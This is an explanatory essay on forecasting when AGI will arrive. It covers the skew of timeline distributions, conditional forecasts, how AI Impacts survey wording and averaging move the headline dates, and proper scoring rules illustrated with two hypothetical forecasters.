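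Scenarios also tend to finish early for a mathematical reason. Suppose AGI needs two more advances in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step gets a story that lasts two years. That is the most likely single story, with a probability of 36%. But the most likely total is six years, at 48%, because either step could be the slow one. Six years is also the median. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, so readers should expect some bias of this kind, even though the title year came from Kokotajlo's old median.

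The same arithmetic can affect computer models. The AI Futures Project warns that setting every input to its median can produce a date quite different from the median of the model's simulations. In the two-step example, each step has a median of one year, so a model run with median inputs would give two years instead of six.

### Two forecasters who agree on 2033

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, have the same median year for AGI, 2033. A's 80% interval is 2030–2036, and B's is 2028–2050. In the table, each year means the end of that year, and values between the stated dates are linearly interpolated.

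| AGI by the end of | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Under 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | Under 10% | 18% |
| 2030 | 10% | 26% |
| 2033 | 50% | 50% |
| 2036 | 90% | 57% |
| 2050 | Over 90% | 90% |

Suppose a government plans to decide at the end of 2029 whether to set up an agency, funded until the end of 2036, to handle the arrival of AGI. If A is right, this plan is sensible, because there is less than a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before the decision and more than an 80% chance that it will arrive during the agency's lifetime.

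B's numbers make it a poor plan. There is an 18% chance that AGI will arrive before the government decides, and a 43% chance that it won't have arrived when the funding runs out. That leaves only a 39% chance that it will arrive while the agency exists. A government that trusted B should decide before 2029 and make the funding renewable. A minister who had heard only "AGI in 2033" would see no problem, because 2033 falls well within the agency's term.

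If 2033 passes without AGI and the forecasters learn nothing else, A's new median will be late 2035 and B's will be the summer of 2044. A will score much better than B if AGI arrives in 2033, and much worse if it arrives in 2045.

Real planners who use Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast face a similar problem. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms and gets a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the following one and 24% after that. Planners who treated the next term as certain because it is the most likely would not prepare for an earlier arrival, or use the extra time if AGI came later. A wide interval also doesn't entitle a minister to pick the most convenient date in it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

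Ord's median for AI that transforms society is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He gives a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have an effect. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and he no longer thinks the five-year delay makes it too late to write another.

One commenter accepted the wide distribution but thought most people should still plan for early arrival. He argued that work aimed at short timelines does more good, partly because fewer people are doing it now and because early arrival is more dangerous. He also expected this work to remain useful if AGI comes late. His disagreement with Ord is partly about dates. He gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, though that milestone could come before the one Ord is forecasting.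 The rest of the disagreement is about how much good people can do if AGI comes early or late, which a forecast of dates doesn't cover.

### Why the late tail is long

B's interval extends five years before the median and 17 years after it. Intervals are often longer on the late side, partly because AGI cannot arrive before today but there is no limit on how late it can arrive.

Uncertainty about speed has the same effect. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the current rate of progress. If progress turns out to be twice as fast, AGI is five years away, and if it is half as fast, AGI is 20 years away. The forecaster is equally unsure in both directions, but AGI could come five years early or ten years late. *AI 2027* says that the change it describes over 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, could plausibly go up to about five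 times faster or slower, so a year's progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Unforeseen obstacles can only add to the delay, so a forecast's range can extend much further after the median than before it. In the August 2026 forecasts for the automated coder, Lifland and colleagues give Lifland's 10% date as June 2027, about two and a half years before his median, and his 90% date as almost 41 years after it. Kokotajlo is far more confident, but even his 80% interval extends ten months before his median and 29 months after it.

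A's symmetrical interval is unusual and needs a justification. A might believe, for example, that only familiar engineering work remains and that its schedule is well understood. Long tails also have a drawback, because an interval that runs to 2070 will be very hard to prove wrong within the working life of today's readers.

### Predictions that cannot fail

"AGI is a few years away" is even safer for the speaker because it sets no deadline. Someone who says it in 2026 could mean 2028 or 2034, and can repeat it in 2034 without withdrawing anything. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people make them. Forecasters have usually replaced such a prediction by the time anyone could check it.

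Some informal forecasts can be partly checked. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. No outcome could contradict the "possibly", but if no such AI exists by the end of 2030, Amodei will have been wrong about something he was nearly sure of. Checking even that requires people to agree on what would count as a country of geniuses.

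Ord suggests telling general audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Only the claim about 2040 can count against the forecasters, because "can't rule out" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%. Giving a probability for 2030 would fix this and add only a word or so.

### Forecasts that depend on something else

A conditional forecast applies only if some assumption holds. Before asking for HLMI dates, AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their median of 2047 is a forecast for a world without, say, a nuclear war. AI Impacts did not give this instruction before its question about the full automation of labour, so the 2116 date covers a wider range of futures. It mentions this difference as one possible contributor to the 69-year gap, but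 doesn't know what explains the gap.

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, because they considered this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Whether it is more informative depends on the reader. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A pension fund can't control that decision, so it needs the overall probability, which includes the chance that somebody slows AI down.

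The fund can calculate that probability by estimating the missing parts. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027 if progress continues at full speed. Suppose the fund thinks there is a 70% chance that it will continue at full speed until then, and a 10% chance of an automated coder by that date if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

OpenAI's 2026 decision to pause part of its frontier training, which Benaich recounts, is a test case for both conditions. The HLMI question assumes no major disruption of human scientific activity, and one company's pause does not seem to be one, although the survey never defined "major".

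The full-speed condition is harder to apply. Read literally, it rules out even a short pause, because a company that could train a model and chooses not to isn't going as fast as is technically feasible. But the example Lifland and colleagues give is government intervention, not a voluntary pause. A company might also pause because it can't yet make its models behave as intended. Brendan Halstead thinks this problem could become the main obstacle to an automated coder, and on that view the time spent solving it is part of the technical work.

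Read literally, the condition would make the forecasts useless for scoring. A forecast is void when its condition fails, so any pause in 2026 would have voided every date in the August update. A looser reading would let forecasters decide afterwards which pauses mattered, and it could excuse a forecast that was too early but not one that was too late. If there is no automated coder by 2032, Kokotajlo could reasonably blame the pauses. If one arrives in early 2027 despite them, he can't blame them for a median that was too late, because pauses should only delay an automated coder.

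A threshold would remove most of this freedom. For example, the forecasters could say that the condition fails if the leading company stops training its most capable model for more than three months in total. They could also publish a second set of dates that applies if the condition fails.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%.

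| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The overall probability reaches 50% halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is near 2057. It does not reach 90% before 2100, so these answers are not enough to calculate an 80% interval. The superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability of AGI by 2047 is also about 40%.

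The 2057 date is approximate because it assumes that probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, and because it combines medians of separate answers, which may come from different people. Suppose, for example, that three panellists give chances of 50%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, chances of 50%, 30% and 70% respectively that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 24% and about 67%, with a median of 25%. The Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

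The correction matters most when comparing the panel's date with an unconditional one. Metaculus's median for its general AI system comes from a distribution that includes arrival after 2100, so 2057 is the better figure to compare with it. The seven-year correction widens the gap between the two dates, although they still refer to different events.

### When one date is useful

Forecasters have good reason to give a single date, because people remember it, repeat it accurately and notice when it passes. Few people will remember an 80% interval for a milestone they have just heard of.

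A single date also lets forecasters write a detailed story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the group was motivated by a lack of good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The foreword to *AI 2027* argues that working through the whole picture makes writers notice questions they had not considered, and compares the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan. A writer whose story had AI arriving "between 2027 and 2070" couldn't specify who would be president or how much computing power China would have. Kokotajlo also uses the scenario to measure progress by estimating how fast reality is moving compared with the story.

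These are good reasons to choose a date for a story, but they don't make it the best summary of what the *AI 2027* authors believe. A detailed scenario will almost certainly get some things wrong, and its date may be one of them. Ord expects some people to dismiss the authors once 2027 passes without incident, because so many media outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. A commenter on his essay thought a scenario set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant longer. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. A subtitle giving the authors' median forecasts could have satisfied both commenters.

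### The least a forecast should report

A forecast can give much more than one year without becoming long. Here is what B might have published instead of "AGI in 2033":

> As of 1 November 2026, I give a 10% chance that AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, will exist by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2050. I give a 4% chance that it will never exist. These figures assume that no government stops frontier training for more than a year, and I think that assumption is 85% likely to hold.

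This gives readers three points on F(t), along with the probability that AGI never arrives, the condition the forecast depends on, and the chance that the condition holds. They can also look up the definition and see which evidence B could have known about. B should still say how the dates would change if a government stopped training, and who will judge whether AGI exists. But the government in the earlier example could see from even this short version that its plan was poor.

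Some audiences won't read that much. A commenter on Ord's essay proposed giving the 25% date, the median and the 75% date. He or she pointed out that test scores for students admitted to American universities are published in a similar form, which teenagers seem to understand. Another commenter doubted that most of his friends would follow even three numbers. For such readers, B could write "2033, but it could easily be 2028 or 2050", and keep the full version available for anyone who wants to check it.

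## How survey wording and averaging move the date

A lone forecaster like B only decides which numbers to publish. People who run a survey also decide how to word the question, how to turn each person's answers into a full forecast, and how to combine the forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reprocessed the raw answers from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey in other ways. The survey's headline date for HLMI was 2047, but other defensible choices could have made it 2040 or 2073.

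### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,714 answered the HLMI question, which came in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, people estimated how many years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years form, they estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

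Adamczewski's tables of the median answers show that the two forms produced different curves. In principle, they should have produced the same one, because each form collects three points on F(t).

| Years after the survey | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

When people were asked to name the year for a given probability, their forecasts reached 50% in 2043, after 20 years, compared with 2063 when people were asked to name the probability for a given year. AI Impacts assigned the two forms of the question at random, so it is very unlikely that the gap arose because one group contained more optimists.

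The effect also appeared in forecasts about retail sales jobs, not just HLMI. About 85% of the people who named years gave these jobs at least an even chance of being fully automated by 2043, compared with about half of those who named probabilities.

Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the survey, had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds, but they don't explain it or know which form is more accurate. One possible explanation is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that there is such a year, which may nudge doubters towards a date they wouldn't otherwise have accepted. After processing the answers, the researchers got a 50% date of 2040 (17 years away) from one form and 2057 (34 years away) from the other. They gave the two forms equal weight, and AI Impacts announced 2047.

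### Tasks and occupations

A smaller group of 774 respondents answered the question about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which concerns every occupation, while the HLMI question concerns every task. Sandkühler and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Yet the published 50% dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

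In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave it unused for several generations. Possibly none of them do, because AI Impacts usually puts different versions of a question to different random groups. The 69-year gap is between two groups' answers and may not match any one researcher's expectations. But two random groups from the same profession should give similar dates for nearly the same event, so something about the questions must account for most of the gap.

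Besides the HLMI question's assumption of undisrupted science, the order of the questions may have mattered. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of its next sample the same occupation questions before the HLMI question.

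Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have given the date when employers would replace people, although the question included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake, so it is evidently easy to make.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is too persistent to be chance. It exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the new 50% dates are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, which is still a gap of 56 years. The researchers still can't explain it.

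The FAOL date is also weak because it relies on extrapolation. In the fixed-years form, respondents gave the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%. At least half of them gave no probability above 10%, so their 50% dates come entirely from the curves AI Impacts fitted to their answers.

### Drawing a curve through three answers

Each respondent gave only three points, so AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each set of answers to estimate what that person would have said about other dates. The gamma distribution is a standard family of lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers, one that sets the curve's shape and one that stretches it along the time axis.

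A gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so it can match any two answers exactly but usually not a third. If it passes through 10% at ten years and 50% at 20 years, it reaches 90% at about 35 years. No gamma curve can fit a respondent who gave those first two answers but said 200 years for the 90% date, to allow for obstacles nobody has thought of.

AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which makes the problem worse at the ends of the curve. If a respondent gives 90% and the curve gives almost 100%, the error is at most ten points, however different the two beliefs are. The fitting procedure can therefore miss that answer with little penalty in order to match the other two. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, so a one-in-ten chance of it taking longer became about one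 in 5,000. He estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

Adamczewski then tried two fixes. The first was to measure error with log loss, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% much more heavily. The second was to use flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither changed the combined forecast much. This finding is easier to believe because he had developed the flexible curves himself and had reason to hope for a bigger effect.

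He doesn't fully understand why so many bad fits distort the result so little, but he suggests that most fits were good enough. The median HLMI answers support this. A gamma curve through 10% at five years and 50% at 20 years reaches 90% at about 52 years, close to the respondents' median answer of 50.

The exact year is still only a rough estimate. Small changes to the code and the data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2059 to 2060. Respondents also think in round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2016 survey were 50, 100 and 200 years, so the apparent precision of a date like 2116 comes only from how the answers were processed.

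### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once every respondent has a curve, we can average the curves by picking a date and averaging the probabilities people give it, or by picking a probability and averaging the dates at which people reach it.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Ruth is certain AGI will arrive within 20 years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Sam thinks the same about the next 200 years. The table gives the number of years within which each thinks AGI has a given probability of arriving.

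| Chance of AGI | Ruth | Sam | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 20 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 18 | 55 |
| 90% | 18 | 180 | 160 | 99 |

Ruth and Sam's joint median is 18 years if we average their probabilities and 55 years by the other method. Ruth gives a 91% chance that AGI will arrive within 18 years and Sam gives 9%, which averages to 50%. When we average probabilities, most of the probability on early dates comes from the person who expects AGI sooner, and most of the probability on late dates comes from the person who expects it later.

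A few very late answers can also dominate an average of years. Among the respondents who named years for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging years is useless with such data, so AI Impacts averages probabilities.

Its method of averaging probabilities also barely distinguishes a small probability from a tiny one. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second case. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But a single answer of 0% can then make the group's result 0%, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

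Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities at each date. Taking the median date at each probability would have given the same curve. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers. His results differ a good deal from those of the published method.

| Answers and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
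| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the FAOL row is from Adamczewski's table, and the survey paper has 2116.)

Most of the shift in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 probably came from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers rather than from using the median. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps HLMI and FAOL apart, his method and the published one give very similar 50% dates. The choice of average matters more for the 20% and 80% dates. The published HLMI forecast takes 79 years to get from 20% to 80%, while the pooled forecast takes 55, even though it includes the much later FAOL answers, because the median ignores how extreme the outlying forecasts are.

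The mean gives a date as late as 2843 because of outliers. Most respondents' curves make FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority are still far lower, and they keep the average probability down for centuries.

The median isn't clearly better than the average, though. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average between them describes almost nobody's view. But the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger, so a few people changing their minds could move it from near 0% to near 100%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement and says he chose it for convenience.

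### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

The chart of a survey forecast can show three quite different kinds of spread, and readers often mistake one for another.

The median answers of five, 20 and 50 years suggest that a typical respondent's own 80% interval for when HLMI will arrive was about 45 years wide.

Of the respondents who named years, about 15% expected an even chance of HLMI within seven years and about 15% thought it would take 50 years or more. Respondents seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much".

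Sampling error is how much the average would probably change if AI Impacts had surveyed a different random sample from the same population of researchers. It shrinks as the sample grows, however much researchers disagree. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the 2022 one, which by itself would roughly halve the sampling error. Its chart has a narrower confidence band around the average, but Sandkühler and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that researchers were converging. Adamczewski says a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

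A survey can have a narrow confidence band even if its respondents are unrepresentative. For the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through publication venues where those companies now publish less. The mix of respondents can change the forecast considerably. In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

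Averaging probabilities also mixes uncertainty with disagreement. If one person is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2130, their average probability that AGI will have arrived stays at 50% for the whole century in between. That average looks like the forecast of someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive, even though both people are certain.

Adamczewski draws the combined curve with a shaded band for the middle half of respondents. For automation of all tasks or occupations, the band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of this width comes from the wording, since his pool contains answers to both questions in both forms. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, not merely divided.

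### One date or several

AI Impacts gives HLMI and FAOL equal prominence, but others rarely do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a result for either milestone. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but the press also favored HLMI. VentureBeat's headline, for example, reported a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years.

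Adamczewski's main argument for pooling is that most readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do, so the researchers may as well choose one that reflects all of the answers. Publishing two dates lets people pick the one that suits them. He also thinks AI Impacts is inconsistent, because its headline results already show only a merged figure for the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two.

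Averaging the two forms of the HLMI question but not averaging HLMI with FAOL is less inconsistent than it looks. Both forms of the HLMI question ask about the same event under the same assumption, so any difference between the answers comes from the wording, and averaging might reduce its effect. Respondents may think of HLMI and FAOL as different events, and only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted. A pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either event, so if HLMI arrived in 2050 and FAOL in 2090, nobody could say whether the pooled date had been early or late.

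The pooled date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted equally. If he had weighted every respondent equally instead, the date would have been earlier.

Pooling makes sense if a reader believes that the two questions describe the same event and that the gap between the answers is pure noise. Other readers are better served by separate dates for each question and each form, with a combined figure underneath. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available. He also urges people not to quote the 50% year alone, and suggests saying that automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

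Another approach is to look for claims that hold however the question is worded. According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts asked four differently worded questions about human extinction or something similar and got medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%, so it reports that the median researcher sees a risk of at least 5%. A similar claim holds for HLMI, since in both forms of the question at least half of the respondents gave it at least a 10% chance by 2033. But the claim does not hold when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance of FAOL by 2033 was zero.

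## How scoring rules turn a forecast into a number

A forecast, whether from one person or a survey of thousands, is a curve F(t) or a few points on one. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better, except for Metaculus's own scores, where higher is better. All of them need a known outcome, so scoring a forecast while the event is still pending takes extra steps.

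### Honesty and the Brier score

Some obvious scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. One such rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they put on whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the roll of a fair die to show the problem. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average. A forecaster who says 5% scores 0.80, and one who says 0% scores even higher.

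A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if stating anything else makes their expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), the standard reference on the subject, traces the general idea back to at least 1952.

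The simplest strictly proper rule for a yes/no question is the Brier score. If a forecaster states probability q, and the outcome o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the penalty is

(q − o)²

To see that it is strictly proper, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. With probability p the penalty will be (1 − q)², and otherwise it will be q². The expected penalty is therefore

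p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. The term before it is zero if q = p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% raises their expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

Forecasters A and B both have a median of 2033 for AGI, but A's 80% interval is 2030–2036 and B's is 2028–2050. Asked whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, A says 10% and B says 26%. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. If AGI arrives by then, A's penalty is 0.81 and B's is 0.55. If it doesn't, A's is 0.01 and B's is 0.07.

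The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score because weather forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts to suit the way their employers marked them. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as modern ones. Ten real forecasts in the paper's example scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

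In modern units, 0.42 becomes 0.21, which is also the average Brier score of the forecaster in the rainy town who announced a 30% chance every morning. Her rival who used 90% and 15% scores 0.12. The third forecaster, who was always certain and was wrong on 18 days out of 100, scores 0.18. By this measure she does better than the first forecaster, because her sharpness more than makes up for her poor calibration.

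A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average, so a dishonest forecast can still score better on a single question. Metaculus gives the example of someone who believes an event is 80% likely but forecasts 99%. If the event happens, that person scores better than an honest forecaster with the same belief.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is

−ln(probability given to what happened)

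The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. On the 2030 question, A's penalty is 2.30 if AGI arrives and 0.11 if it doesn't, while B's penalties are 1.35 and 0.30, respectively.

The log score differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. If the forecast was 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.980. If it was 0.1%, the penalty is 0.998, which is only slightly higher because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. The log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 between the same two forecasts, and it has no upper limit. At 0% it is infinite, and the forecaster's average then stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

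This changes the ranking in the rainy town. The forecaster who always said 30% has an average log score of 0.61, and the one who used 90% and 15% has 0.40. The forecaster who was always certain gets an infinite penalty and drops from second place to last. Readers who think a forecaster should never say "certainly dry" before a rainy day will prefer the log score, but an infinite penalty may seem absurd to those who can tolerate an occasional confident mistake.

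For an arrival date, the score uses the probability the forecaster gave to the year AGI arrives. The continuous version uses the height of the probability curve at the exact date. A and B published only three points each, so calculating their scores requires some assumptions. Suppose both give no probability to arrival before 2027, put their last 10% between the end of their interval and the end of 2060, and spread probability evenly between the known points. A then gives 13.3% to 2032 and B gives 8%, so if AGI arrives that year, A scores 2.01 and B scores 2.53. If it arrives in 2040, to which A gave 0.4% and B gave 2.4%, A scores 5.48 and B scores 3.75.

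A bare forecast of "2033", taken literally, puts 100% probability on one year. Its log score is zero if AGI arrives in 2033 and infinite if it arrives in any other year. Few people who name a year mean that they are certain of it, but the log score is calculated only from the forecast as stated.

### The interval score

Many forecasters publish an 80% interval and little else. The interval score uses only the two ends. For an interval from l to u that is meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

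(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year that AGI's arrival falls outside the interval adds ten points to the score. If AGI arrives in 2032, inside both intervals, A scores 6 and B scores 22, the widths of their intervals in years. If it arrives in 2040, B still scores 22, but A's interval misses by four years, so A scores 6 + 40 = 46.

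Because of the factor of ten, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Moving the late end of the interval a year later always adds one point for width, but it takes ten points off the penalty if AGI arrives after that. The extra year improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of a later arrival is above 10%, so the late end should be the date by which they think AGI is 90% likely to have arrived. The same reasoning applies to the early end.

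For a 50% interval, such as Metaculus's range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the general AI system, the factor is four instead of ten. If the system appeared in October 2040, the interval score would be about 24.5. Using ten by mistake would give 48.5.

Gneiting and Raftery trace this score to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They tested it on 100,000 simulated forecasts, comparing three ways of making 95% intervals for a series whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. All three methods produced intervals that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average scored worse than one with slightly wider intervals (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better), because its intervals shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. Someone who checked only coverage and average width would have picked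 the wrong method.

The August forecasts for the automated coder show how much a long tail can worsen an interval score. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, from January 2027 to April 2030, is just over three years wide, and Lifland's, from June 2027 to October 2070, is about 43. If the automated coder arrives by early 2034, Kokotajlo will have the better score, even if it arrives almost four years after his interval ends. Lifland's penalty for a wide interval is reasonable by his own beliefs, because he gives a 10% chance of an arrival after October 2070 or never, and any arrival that late would add more than 400 points to Kokotajlo's penalty.

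A forecaster who gives more than a 10% chance to "never" has no 90% date, so their interval has no end and its score is infinite. Nobody can score the Forecasting Research Institute's panel this way, because its answers include no 90% date.

### Scoring a bare year

The usual score for a single date is its absolute error, the number of years between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 2033 scores 1 if AGI arrives in 2032 and 7 if it arrives in 2040. A and B, whose shared median is 2033, would get the same score as each other and as someone who chose 2033 at random.

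Even this comparison is fair only if the year is a median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the median minimizes expected absolute error, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. Under the assumptions above, B's median is 2033 but the mean is around the start of 2038. If AGI arrives in 2032, the median is off by one year and the mean by about six.

Under the wrong error measure, an expert can score worse than someone who predicts the same number every day. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. A statistician knew exactly how the values arose and always predicted the true mean. An optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error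 relative to the forecast. If the statistician had known she would be judged on absolute error, she could have predicted the median, which was less than half the mean, and scored 0.86.

Gneiting concludes that asking people for a single-number forecast and then scoring its error is meaningful only if they know the error measure in advance or have been told which statistic to report.

A forecast of the most likely date, like the one in *AI 2027*, is harder to score. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode, or most likely value, among the statistics for which no error measure consistently makes the honest answer best. If the forecast is for a calendar year, counting only hits and misses avoids this problem, but it treats an error of one year the same as an error of 50.

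### The continuous ranked probability score

Every arrival forecast contains the answers to a long list of yes/no questions: will AGI exist by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them. In full, it covers every moment and not just the end of each year:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

Here T is the date on which AGI arrives, and 1{t ≥ T} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. Adding up one question per year is simpler and gives nearly the same result. If AGI arrives in 2032, A's score is the sum of these penalties:

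| AGI by the end of | A's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | No | 0.010 |
| 2031 | 23% | No | 0.054 |
| 2032 | 37% | Yes | 0.401 |
| 2033 | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| 2034 | 63% | Yes | 0.134 |
| 2035 | 77% | Yes | 0.054 |
| 2036 | 90% | Yes | 0.010 |
| All other years to 2060 | – | – | 0.084 |

A's total is 1.00. B's is 2.48, because B was less sure both that AGI would not arrive before 2032 and that it would arrive soon afterwards. If AGI arrives in 2040, A's total is 4.78 and B's is 3.31.

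A bare "2033" is equivalent to giving 0% for every year before 2033 and 100% from then on. If AGI arrives in 2040, those probabilities are completely wrong for the ends of 2033 to 2039, with a penalty of 1 each, and right for all other years. The penalties add up to 7, the absolute error in years. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this puts bare dates and full distributions on the same scale. "2033" scores as well as A's whole distribution if AGI arrives in 2032, but much worse if it arrives in 2040.

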